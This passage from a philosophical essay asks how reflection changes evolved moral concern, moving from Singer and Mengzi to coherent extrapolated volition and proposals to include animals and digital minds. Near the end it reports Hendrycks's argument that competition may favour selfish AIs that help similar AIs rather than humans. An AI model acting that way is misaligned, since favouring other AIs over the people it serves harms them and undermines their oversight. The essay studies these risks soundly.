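| Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 62.5 | 31.25 | 6.25 |
| Equal weights | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| A floor of 20 each, the other 40 by the old weights | 45 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The child loses about 4 units when the stranger joins the circle, and another 29 when everybody gets equal weight. With the floor, the stranger gets more than three times as much as under the old weights, but the child still gets twice as much as the stranger. Only equal weights remove the parent's partiality, though people could describe any of these changes as expanding the circle.

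The floor is a compromise between the other two, but it also reflects the view that basic needs have a claim on anyone who can help, and that people may favour their own once those needs are met. Singer would ask why the claim stops at 20. The stranger has less than the child and the same needs, so the next unit would do the stranger more good, and equal consideration requires the parent to give it up. A defender of the floor has to say that being someone's child is itself a reason to get more from her, which Singer denies.

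We can't tell from the numbers what role a value plays. One parent may give her child 45 units because she loves him, and another because she thinks children do best when their own parents provide for them. To tell them apart, we would have to change the facts. If a public nursery began to look after the child better than either parent could, the second parent would have no reason to keep favouring him, while the first would still want to. Most parents are probably like the first, as the return to family life on the kibbutzim suggests.

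### Empathy, fairness, loyalty, revenge and disgust

People empathize best with particular individuals, and Singer gives examples of what goes wrong when many people are affected. People who would be horrified at stealing an elderly neighbour's welfare cheque cheat on their taxes. Men who would never punch a child in the face drop bombs on hundreds of children. A government is more likely to spend millions trying to rescue one trapped miner than to spend the money on traffic signals that would save many more lives over the years. Someone who thinks about the miner and the traffic signals can extend her concern to drivers she will never meet, and she may stop relying on empathy to decide who gets help. She has then generalized her concern for people's lives and treats empathy as a useful means that sometimes misleads.

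Fairness seems to start with keeping track of favours, and apes may do something like it. De Waal watched a chimpanzee, Puist, help another, Luit, fend off an attacker. When the same attacker later turned on Puist, she beckoned to Luit, who did nothing. Once the attack was over, she furiously attacked Luit. Capuchin monkeys that had learned to do a task for a food pellet often rejected the pellet if they saw a neighbour get a grape for the same work.

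The Golden Rule extends reciprocity from partners to everybody, but removes the permission to refuse help to those who gave none. Someone who thinks fairness means not making an exception of oneself would see this as a generalization. A worker who resents idle colleagues on equal pay thinks fairness is about contribution, and for him following the rule seems to mean giving that up. Singer keeps repayment as a rule. If a neighbour gets your car started, you owe her a favour, because such rules increase the help that everybody gets.

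A person can generalize family loyalty in two ways. She can extend the love she has for her family to strangers, as the ideal of brotherhood suggests. If she did this fully, she would have no partiality left, because she would love her brother no more than anyone else. Or she can extend to everyone the permission she claims for herself, so that every parent may put their own children first. A mother who pays for extra lessons then has to accept that the parents of her daughter's rivals may do the same. Her partiality stays as strong as before, but she also has to respect other people's.

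Repayment includes revenge, which appears early in life. In experiments at Yale, eight-month-old babies who had seen one puppet hinder another preferred a puppet that punished the hinderer to one that rewarded it. The Greek historian Polybius described how bystanders come to share a victim's resentment by imagining themselves in the same situation. The desire for revenge can therefore widen quite easily into indignation about wrongs done to strangers. Most societies have replaced blood feuds, in which both sides may think themselves the injured party, with settled procedures for judging disputes.

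If everyone's interests count equally, an offender's suffering is as bad as anyone else's, so punishment is justified only if it prevents something worse. A punishment that inflicts 10 units of harm on the offender and prevents 15 passes this test, and one that prevents nothing fails it. People who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer may want both punishments. Someone who reasons impartially can come to want wrongs against anyone in the world punished, while no longer valuing punishment for its own sake.

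Of these values, disgust is the most likely to disappear altogether. Disgust at incest has no beneficiaries, so extending it would only mean condemning more things. Contraception also removes most of the danger that this disgust guards against. But Singer would keep some feelings of repulsion even though he rejects the moral judgments they prompt. He thinks it would be right to push the stranger off the footbridge to save five people, but he suspects it is good that the idea repels us. Someone who could do it without a qualm might also do it when it saved nobody.

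These results depend heavily on the test people apply when they reflect. Singer asks whose interests a value serves, a test that concern for others tends to pass and disgust tends to fail. Someone who believes that mutilating a corpse is wrong, although the dead feel nothing, will reject this test and may keep the belief however long they reflect, much as Haidt's students kept their verdict on incest. Reflection purges such values only in people who already accept, or come to accept, that only interests matter.

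### Mengzi and the king's ox

Some philosophers have wanted to widen concern without making it equal. One of the earliest was Mengzi, or Mencius (372–289 BCE), an early Confucian who argued that human nature is good (Ramsey 2018, *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1*). Mengzi thought that everyone has four "sprouts", the feelings of compassion, shame and respect and the ability to approve and disapprove, and that people can cultivate each into a virtue. His evidence for compassion was that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, without first thinking of the parents' gratitude or of their own reputation.

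Mengzi's best-known example is King Xuan of Qi, a bad ruler who saw a frightened ox on its way to slaughter for a ceremony, couldn't bear the sight, and told his servants to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was stingy. Mengzi defended him, explaining that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. He then asked why a king whose kindness reached an animal did nothing for his people. Mengzi thought the king simply wasn't trying, like someone who claims he can lift a great weight but not a feather.

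It is not obvious how the king could follow this advice. If only feelings move people to act, and he feels little for his subjects, Mengzi is asking him to act on compassion he doesn't have. Perhaps the king should notice that the ox and his subjects both suffer without deserving it, and infer that he should help both. A commenter in *Analogical Reasoning*, a discussion on an academic blog, describes another reading, from the scholar P. J. Ivanhoe. On this reading, the king has to recognize that he has the same spontaneous reaction in both cases, which other feelings easily drown out unless he learns to notice and cultivate it.

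The two readings differ on what reflection does. If the king makes an inference, his demand for consistency extends his concern. But he could also have been consistent by deciding that the ox didn't matter either, and he had shown little regard for consistency when he had a sheep killed in its place. If he recognizes a feeling, his compassion already covered his subjects to some degree, and reflection only brings it out. The second reading better explains why Mengzi never worries that the king will become consistent by caring less. It also makes Mengzi's method less useful for anyone who looks inward and finds no feeling for strangers.

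*Political implications of compassion in Mencius* (2024) places Mengzi between two extremes of his time, the self-love taught by the Yangists and the universal love taught by the Mohists. Mengzi told rulers that they didn't have to give up their own pleasures as long as they shared them with the people. He took love of parents and respect for elder brothers as given, and thought that goodness consisted in extending them to the world. But he didn't want people to feel the same towards everyone. In one passage, he says that a gentleman is affectionate to his kin, benevolent to people in general and sparing with animals.

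Mengzi's circle therefore has a very wide scope but unequal weights, so it is more like the floor in the 100-unit example than the equal division. His advice is easier to follow than Singer's because he asks people for more of something they already feel, but it is also much vaguer. Mengzi told King Xuan to weigh things properly, but not how much he might spend on his park while his subjects were hungry. Equal consideration of interests at least gives an answer to that question.

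### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought that impartial theories misrepresent loyalty even when they permit it. In an essay from the 1970s, he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A defender of impartial morality might say that the man may save her because everyone could accept a rule allowing people to save their wives. Williams replied that a man who needed this reason would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

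Singer can reasonably reply that the justification applies to the choice of a social code, and that the code works better if the husband doesn't think about the justification while his wife is drowning. But he may afterwards ask himself whether he would stop caring especially about her if special care turned out to do no general good. If he would, his wife has a complaint against him, and if he wouldn't, his love never depended on the justification. Williams's example is therefore a good argument that many people value loyalty for its own sake, and that they wouldn't recognize it in the version Singer brings back, which justifies it by the general good it does.

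The example doesn't show how much weight loyalty should have. An impartial observer would not object to the husband's choice, since he saves one life either way. Godwin's fire is a harder test because more people would benefit if the stranger survived. "Because he's my son" is also a bad reason for a judge to acquit a murderer.

Mengzi considered a case much like the judge's. Asked what Shun, a legendary sage-king, would have done if his own father had killed a man, Mengzi answered that Shun would not have stopped the judge from making the arrest. He would have thrown away his kingdom like a worn-out shoe, secretly carried his father off to live by the sea, and been happy there. Shun accepts that the law must be impartial while he is king, but he won't let it take his father. The victim's family might not admire this solution, but Shun's final loyalty to his father has limits, because he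 gives up the throne rather than use the power of the state to protect him.

### How a means becomes an end

Singer suggests that reflection can lead people to value impartiality itself, rather than only extend feelings they already had. Hume seems to rule this out, since he held that reason can only direct existing desires, not create new ones. Singer agrees that reasoning alone never produces an action, but he thinks that using a tool can change what people use it for. People built cars to get to places, then discovered that they enjoyed driving and began going for Sunday drives just for pleasure. Similarly, he suggests, people first reason impartially to justify their conduct to others, and then find that they prefer to act on the conclusions.

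Cognitive dissonance, people's discomfort with inconsistency, makes it possible for reasoning to extend values beyond their original function. Singer argues that people first recognize an inconsistency and then want to avoid it, so they feel this discomfort because they can reason. Suppose a farmer whose field lies at the bottom of an irrigation ditch argues for years that everyone along it should take an equal share of the water. At first she argues this only because she would otherwise go short. Then she inherits a field at the top. She could now take extra water at night, but it bothers her that this would conflict with everything she has said. She takes her equal share, and after a few seasons she would be ashamed to do anything else, even though the principle she adopted to get more water now leaves her with less than she could take.

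The farmer could easily have decided instead that upstream farmers deserve more because they maintain the sluice. Singer also says that people's desires to further their own interests and those of their families are biologically older than the desire for consistency, and often stronger. He had only a little evidence about how many people end up like the farmer. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg claimed that children's moral thinking develops from concern with reward and punishment, through loyalty to the group's standards, to principles independent of both. Some studies found that children who were better at taking another person's role were also more generous. A few found no link between moral reasoning and behaviour, and Kohlberg's scoring may have favoured children who were good with words. Singer called the theory an interesting speculation.

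Even where the process works, it adds a final value without removing any. A mother who comes to care about fairness for its own sake loves her child no less, so she now has two values that can conflict. To purge her partiality, she would also have to believe that her love matters only so far as it serves everyone. A dislike of inconsistency doesn't give her a reason to believe this, because a rule that lets every parent favour their own child is consistent.

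The process also works on family loyalty. Suppose a society taught its members to look after their own families only because Singer had convinced its leaders that this served everyone. Children there would love their parents before they could follow the argument, and many would go on to value that love for its own sake. Within a generation, family loyalty would again be an end, although the leaders had adopted it as a means.

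## What would extrapolated volition make of evolved concern?

People reflect with limited knowledge and often make excuses, so how their values actually change doesn't show how they would change with better reflection. A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want after idealized reflection, for instance with more knowledge and better thinking. The idea has a practical use if somebody builds an AI far more capable than humans, as some people expect. The builders would have to give it a goal, and if they didn't trust their own moral opinions, they could tell it to predict what people would want after idealized reflection and bring that about. What happened to foreigners, animals and any new kinds of mind would then depend on how idealized reflection affects evolved concern.

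### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

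An AI following CEV would predict everyone's wishes under four idealizations:

- *If we knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *If we thought faster.* Somebody with a complicated plan for reaching a banana gets another week to think, and finds a simple one.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
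- *If we had grown up farther together.* The AI predicts how people would influence one another, instead of what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The third idealization matters most for evolved concern, because it relies on people's wishes about their own wishes. If a mother wishes she were fairer to other people's children, the AI would predict what a fairer version of her would want. If she is proud of putting her own child first, the AI would have no reason to change that preference.

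The AI would then act only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky would consider how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, confused preference of 60 percent. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. He partly took these rules back in the same paper, because compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it. But he kept the idea that the AI shouldn't force an answer where there is none. Years later, he restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. He wrote there that nearly everybody might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should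 prevent the first and not interfere with the second.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would extrapolate the wishes of the people alive when the AI starts. Yudkowsky left their extrapolated majority to decide whether chimpanzees get a say in the next round. He meant CEV as a starting point that humanity could use to choose something better. The Arbital entry calls CEV much too hard a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

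CEV starts from what people want, not from the evolutionary function of their wants. Selection still influences the result because it shaped those wants, and Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolation has to start from people as they are. Street's objection that reflection relies on evolved values therefore doesn't count against him, since he doesn't claim to discover truths that hold whatever humans think. He allowed that Singer might be right. If some chain of moral logic were so evident that any open-minded person had to follow it, extrapolation would find it, but he didn't expect this to happen.

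*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls extrapolated volition loosely defined and offers evolutionary psychology as an alternative basis for telling an AI what humans value. Evolutionary psychology might better describe the values that extrapolation starts from. It would include the fact that parents love their own children more than other people's, but that fact doesn't settle whether an AI should preserve, reduce or ignore the difference.

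### Why reflection might widen the circle

Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would include moral growth. He thought humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over a few thousand years, but he was troubled by how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. People today may be doing something that their descendants will view the way we view slavery, and his possible examples included keeping chimpanzees in cages. An AI that could predict their horror would stop the practice now.

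The expanding circle gives some reason for hope about CEV. Most American adults already agree that farmed animals feel pain much as humans do, and most of them eat farmed animals. Extrapolated people would know what happens on farms and in slaughterhouses, and they would have argued with one another for years. These idealizations would remove many of the excuses that people find when they reason alone, as Jefferson did about his slaves.

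Yudkowsky also expected kindness to survive when the AI combines everyone's wishes. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so theirs add up.

This argument works even if nobody's circle widens. Suppose three mothers each care only about their own child. If there is enough food, all three will accept a policy that feeds all three children. Combining partial wishes can produce fairly impartial care for everyone whose wishes are in the base, and for anyone they love, but it does nothing for a hen that nobody loves. The hope that reflection widens concern therefore matters most for beings whose wishes are not in the base, such as animals and any digital minds that people may create.

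For these beings, CEV has to rely on a theory of moral progress. *Value evolution* identifies two assumptions behind CEV's appeal. The first is that morality has been getting better, and the second is that this is because people are getting smarter and closer to reflective equilibrium, a state in which their general principles and particular judgments fit together. The history of the moral circle supports the first assumption for humans since the late eighteenth century, but much less for farmed animals. The campaign against the slave trade gives the second some support.

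The computer engineer Wei Dai is more pessimistic. In his 2021 post *Morality is Scary*, he suggested that for most people morality is largely a contest for status within their group, and that philosophers are unusual in trying to work it out by reflection. Groups have given status for persecuting outsiders as well as for helping them. If Dai is right, growing up farther together could mean more competition for status. Yudkowsky would let extrapolated people exclude social influences they disapprove of, but people who care most about their group's admiration may not disapprove of its influence on them.

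### Agreeing to widen the circle but not how far

Even if reflection widened most people's circles, they might disagree about how far. The table gives invented numbers for 100 people after ideal reflection.

| People | Whom they count | Ban cruelty to mammals and birds | Protect insects | Give animals' similar interests equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | every sentient being, equally | for | for | for |
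| 45 | humans, and mammals and birds at a low weight | for | no view | against |
| 25 | humans only | no view | no view | against |
| 10 | humans only, with freedom to use animals as they like | against | against | against |

Sixty-five of the 100 people count animals, and they would probably get the ban on cruelty, which has 65 supporters and 10 opponents. Equal weight for animals, which Singer wants, has 20 supporters and 80 opponents. People who agree that animals count can therefore disagree about how much weight to give them, and an AI that acted only on agreement would enforce a minimum that most of the people who count animals could accept.

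Insects are a harder case because 70 people have no view. If the AI treats this as a failure to agree and leaves the matter alone, it isn't neutral, because whoever owns a field then decides what happens to the insects in it. Disagreement about pizza toppings is different because each person can eat their own pizza.

Weighing wishes by their strength could help the insects. The Arbital entry argues that vegans don't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligent AI was meeting their needs. A small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it. This argument is good for meat, which people could presumably replace, but weaker where animals or digital minds stand in the way of something people want very much.

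How the AI combines the wishes also matters. Yudkowsky had borrowed a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which every view has a limited amount of influence and spends it on the decisions it cares about most. In the original version, if the parties can't agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Thomas Cederborg noticed the danger in this. Say that a good future is worth 1 to everybody else, and that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for others, worth −100. The value of failing to agree is then

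0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

so everyone else would rather accept almost any bargain than let the talks fail, even one that gave the 1 percent nearly all the world's resources. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject random dictatorship as the fallback. In this example, 99 percent of people can have a wide moral circle and still get a terrible result.

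Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organization, were also hopeful but worried in their 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*. They doubted that reflection would lead most people both to agree on the correct values and to act on them. They were more hopeful about bargains. Someone who cares mainly about his family and someone who cares about insects could each get much of what they want, since a rich future would have enough resources for that. But threats like the one in Cederborg's example can spoil such bargains.

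### When reflection would narrow the circle

Some people might care about fewer beings after reflecting. A man who pities a fox in a trap may be ashamed of his pity and wish he were tougher. If he were more the person he wished he were, he would walk past the fox. A woman who tips waiters she will never see again may learn why such generosity evolved, and decide to stop. Neither has necessarily made a mistake in reasoning.

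Yudkowsky imagined that only 20 percent of humanity cared about niceness after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might let anyone with a computer create innocent sentient beings and torture them, because the rule wouldn't harm anybody who voted for it. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write protections into the starting design, because he thought he would get some of them wrong and would be imposing his own morality on everyone else.

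He answered people who think most humans are rotten by asking what they were comparing humans with. If someone can imagine kinder people and prefer them, that preference exists in a human mind and would be part of what the AI extrapolates. This is reassuring about people who are cruel and wish they weren't, but not about the man with the fox, who would become less compassionate as he came closer to his ideal.

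Checking the result in advance would also be difficult. Yudkowsky pointed out that most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled at interracial marriage if they could have seen the year 2000. He was sure that something in a good future would horrify people today, so their horror at a forecast wouldn't show whether humanity had improved or got worse. In 2004 he considered appointing one broad-minded person, a "Last Judge", to look at the outcome and approve or reject it.

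The Arbital entry proposes a more elaborate check. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition, then ask whether the extrapolated contributors to the project would approve the result. If they wouldn't, it would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore the wishes and welfare of others. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. Yudkowsky thought people who would act unilaterally could hardly complain if others unilaterally left that part of them out. But the filter depends on who counts as "others". If only living humans count, it would not exclude someone who treats every human scrupulously but would happily torture digital minds, though the contributors might still reject the result.

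### One mother and two procedures

The four idealizations give people better information and more time, but they leave open how people should resolve a conflict in their own values. For example, a mother might be sure that she may favour her own child and that "because it is mine" is never a reason, but also think that favouring someone requires a reason. When two children are alike except that one is hers, these beliefs can't all be true.

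Under a procedure that gives priority to general principles and revises judgments about cases, she concludes that she may not favour her child, except as a way of serving children in general. In the terms used earlier, reflection has purged her partiality as a final value. Under a procedure that gives priority to firm judgments about cases and revises principles, she concludes that "because it is mine" is sometimes a reason, perhaps when it refers to a child and not to a race or a country. Both versions of her know the same facts, have thought for equally long and hold consistent beliefs.

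Agreement among people doesn't solve this problem. Suppose everyone held the mother's three beliefs. An AI using the first procedure would find that humanity unanimously wanted help shared equally among children with equal needs, while an AI using the second would find that humanity unanimously wanted parents to be free to put their own children first. Both results would be coherent, and the programmers would have chosen between them when they chose the procedure.

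The same choice affects who is in the circle. Many people are sure that they may eat chicken, and also that a creature's suffering doesn't matter less because of its species. A procedure that protects principles would tend to include chickens in the circle, while one that protects judgments about cases could lead people to drop the principle and keep believing they may eat chicken.

A third procedure would have the person give up whichever belief they hold less firmly. Suppose the mother is 90 percent sure that she may favour her child and 92 percent sure that "because it is mine" is never a reason. She would give up favouring her child. But suppose she first hears Bernard Williams's example of the husband and his drowning wife, and her confidence in favouring loved ones rises to 95 percent. She would then give up the principle. If she first hears about a judge who acquits his son, she may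 become surer of the principle instead. CEV requires considering every argument, but the order could still affect the result, because once she has given up one belief, she will judge later arguments by the beliefs she has left.

Yudkowsky's formula includes the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI could let the mother choose the procedure. But it would need a procedure to work out what she would choose. If that procedure protects principles, she may conclude that general principles should take priority, since a rule for settling conflicts is itself a general principle. If it protects cases, she may reject the principle-protecting procedure because of what it does to her child. Each procedure can therefore lead her to endorse it. The Arbital entry lists "greater self-control" among the directions of extrapolation and notes that this raises the question of which parts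 of the self should control which others. The mother's choice of procedure depends on how that question is answered.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, discusses such problems for a broader view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He had found this view the most plausible account of ethics, but was bothered by its circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. The mother's case illustrates the first two problems, because she needs a value to choose the procedure that determines what she should value, and because several procedures seem equally good. Passivity concerns people who wait for their idealized selves to tell them what matters. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate their idealized selves and have to create themselves, often here and now. On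 his view, the mother has to decide what kind of parent to be. She can consult an idealized version of herself, but she also decides how much authority to give it.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he didn't mind as long as the world was a nice place to live. That is reasonable if the results differ only in details, but a stranger's child would get very different amounts of help under the mother's two procedures.

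*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a related worry by comparing a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a mathematical game. With enough knowledge, the hunter might come to want what the scientist wants, but it is unclear whether he would have discovered his own wishes or acquired someone else's. Yudkowsky described a similar problem with his hypothetical Fred, who he thought would probably have designed a different AI if chance had taken his education down a different path.

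### Putting every sentient being in the base

If human reflection can't be relied on to include animals, the designers could include them from the start. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret proposes a version called Sentientist CEV. Its goal is to bring about what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in more ideal circumstances. Humans, hens, wild animals and possible digital minds would all be among those whose volition is extrapolated.

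Moret argues by analogy. Suppose a company extrapolated only its chief executive's volition, or only men's. After enough reflection, the executive might care about everybody, and men might care about women as much as about themselves. But hardly anyone would accept the risk that they wouldn't, since the people left out would count only as far as the people included happened to care about them. Moret thinks animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV, and at greater risk, because humans usually care more about those who resemble them and because of how they already treat farmed animals.

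Moret is most concerned about suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. A civilization that cared little about animals might spread wildlife to other planets because people enjoy nature. It might also run detailed simulations containing many digital creatures that suffer. Such beings are easier to harm in huge numbers than humans are. Digital minds may be easy to copy, and people may not recognize their suffering. A population of wild animals can go on suffering without anyone maintaining it, whereas humans would try to escape or rebel. Moret claims only that the chance of such outcomes isn't negligible and that the harm would be enormous.

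Moret proposes that the AI should always act on the volitions of those who exist at the time, and include new beings once they exist. If it instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create beings that are easy to satisfy. For example, if it created 8 trillion minds that wanted only to keep a light switched on, 8 billion humans would make up about 0.1 percent of the total. Under Moret's rule, those already included would have a say in which beings come next.

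The Arbital entry gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out. Designers might be wrong that animals matter, and if they are right, extrapolated humans will include them anyway. Extrapolated animals might want bizarre things, such as to become "God-Emperors" who rule over other suffering animals. People who care about animals should have to use their own share of influence to protect them, since people who don't care have as much right to a say.

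Yudkowsky admits that the first two reasons alone would equally justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. His case therefore depends on the third, which combines fairness with politics. Everyone alive is a simple group to agree on, and people who were left out might fight the project. Animals can't protest, but neither can babies or uncontacted tribes, and Yudkowsky includes those people, partly because he thinks it would be wrong to ignore powerless living people and partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. Moret could give both reasons for including hens. One reader of the Arbital entry objected that people could as easily defend including everyone who has ever lived, or weighting votes by current influence, and that equal votes would take from researchers and investors much of the power they have now.

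Moret answers the first reason by arguing, as Sebo does, that a realistic chance of sentience is enough for a being to deserve some consideration. He answers the charge that his proposal is undemocratic by saying that everyone a decision affects has a claim to a say in it. He adds that if past decision-makers had followed what seemed socially acceptable, they would have left out many powerless humans. He replies to the worry about violent animals that their victims would be in the base too, and that few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape unbearable pain.

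On this last reply, Sentientist CEV could protect hens without anyone becoming more impartial, because each hen's volition would oppose her own suffering, as each mother's volition favoured her own child. But the outcome would also depend heavily on the extrapolated volitions of animals, and Moret concedes that we have no idea what these would be like. If the base included only humans and a hundred billion farmed animals, and the AI counted every individual equally, humans would make up about 7 percent of it. Including insects would reduce that share to almost nothing.

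It is also unclear what extrapolating a squirrel would mean. Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and that the AI could model a squirrel with more knowledge and better reasoning, just as it would a person. That covers the first two idealizations, but the third requires a squirrel that is more the squirrel it wished it were, and squirrels presumably have no such wishes. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about infants. He doubted that a six-month-old's mind contains any aim of becoming an adult, so extrapolating a baby on its own terms might produce something very unlike a grown human. For the squirrel, the AI would have to use someone else's idea of improvement, probably a human one.

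A simpler possibility is to give animals' present interests a fixed weight without extrapolating them. An AI can know that a hen wants to move her wings without working out what she would want if she could reason about justice. This would avoid the bizarre volitions that extrapolation might produce, but people would have to choose the weight, and Yudkowsky's worry about making a mistake permanent would apply to that choice.

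Moret also replies to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that CEV would replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself. Moret says the AI would upgrade models of people's minds, not the people themselves. If the improved models later favoured enhancing real humans or animals, they could choose gradual methods that preserve each individual's identity.

He is less sure that anyone should attempt Sentientist CEV. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then misjudge their suffering. A programming error that reversed the AI's goal would do more harm the better the goal was. Campaigning for the proposal could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than under ordinary CEV. He concludes that the reasons for including all sentient beings are very strong but that other considerations may outweigh them.

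Moret and Yudkowsky disagree partly about which mistake would be harder to correct. If designers wrongly exclude animals, extrapolated humans may correct this, but only if reflection extends their concern to animals. If designers wrongly include animals, humans may no longer have enough influence to remove them. Moret's proposal is therefore safer for animals if human reflection is unreliable, and riskier for humans if animal volitions are as strange as Yudkowsky fears.

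### Would other reasoners widen their concern?

People could let a superintelligent AI work out for itself what is right, instead of extrapolating anyone's volition. The safety of this approach depends on whether reasoning leads non-human minds to impartiality too.

Singer expected any rational social beings to tend towards equal consideration of interests, since they too would have to justify themselves to one another. If he is right that reasoners then discover a principle that applies to everyone, it matters much less whose values are extrapolated, because humans, hens made wise and machines would all approach that principle from different starting points.

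But if reasons have to be impartial only so that listeners will accept them, the result depends on who is listening. An AI that worked mainly with other AIs would have to justify itself to them, and humans might be in the position of foreigners to Singer's early tribes. An AI that worked alone would have nobody to persuade, so it could reason very well about how to get what it wanted without needing an impartial justification.

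Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent AI could want only to make paperclips. If someone extrapolated its values by giving it more knowledge and time, it would probably plan its paperclip production better. The Arbital entry makes the same point to people who want to let a superintelligence decide what is right. They haven't given the AI a question to answer unless they can say what distinguishes rightness from the number of paperclips.

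Both views can be true, since Bostrom is describing which minds are possible and Singer how reasoning social creatures tend to develop. Singer granted that a human can be a consistent egoist, so an AI presumably can too. Singer's expectation therefore gives some reason for hope about AIs that live among others and care what they think, but it doesn't justify handing control to an AI whose values nobody understands.

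In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, discusses Singer's idea along with other mechanisms that made humans cooperative. He argues that competition among AIs is likely to favour selfish ones, and that the mechanisms behind human altruism may not lead AIs to treat humans well. Kin altruism, for instance, could lead similar AIs to help one another rather than humans.

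Impartial AIs might not be good for humans either. If an AI followed Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, and digital minds outnumbered people a thousand to one, their interests would usually outweigh people's when the two conflicted. Someone who accepts the principle may think this is right. Most people's extrapolated volitions would probably give more weight to their own children, which is one reason to extrapolate the volition of humans rather than that of an AI.

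If better reasoning doesn't bring a machine's values closer to ours, it may not bring another person's closer either. In a series of essays on AI and otherness, Carlsmith describes a tendency in thinking about AI risk to see more and more agents, including other humans, as too dangerous to trust with reshaping the universe according to their values on reflection. Taken to its conclusion, this tendency would leave each person trusting only her own extrapolated volition, and the mother's two procedures suggest she shouldn't be too sure of even that.

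Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of distrust is practical. Before anyone knows the results, a person who wants the AI to extrapolate only her volition cannot persuade anyone else, because each of them could make the same demand. She can agree to extrapolate everyone's, whether or not she expects them to converge. The situation has the same structure as Singer's dispute over nuts, with the whole world as the tribe. The hens still take no part, so their interests are represented only if some of the humans speak for them.
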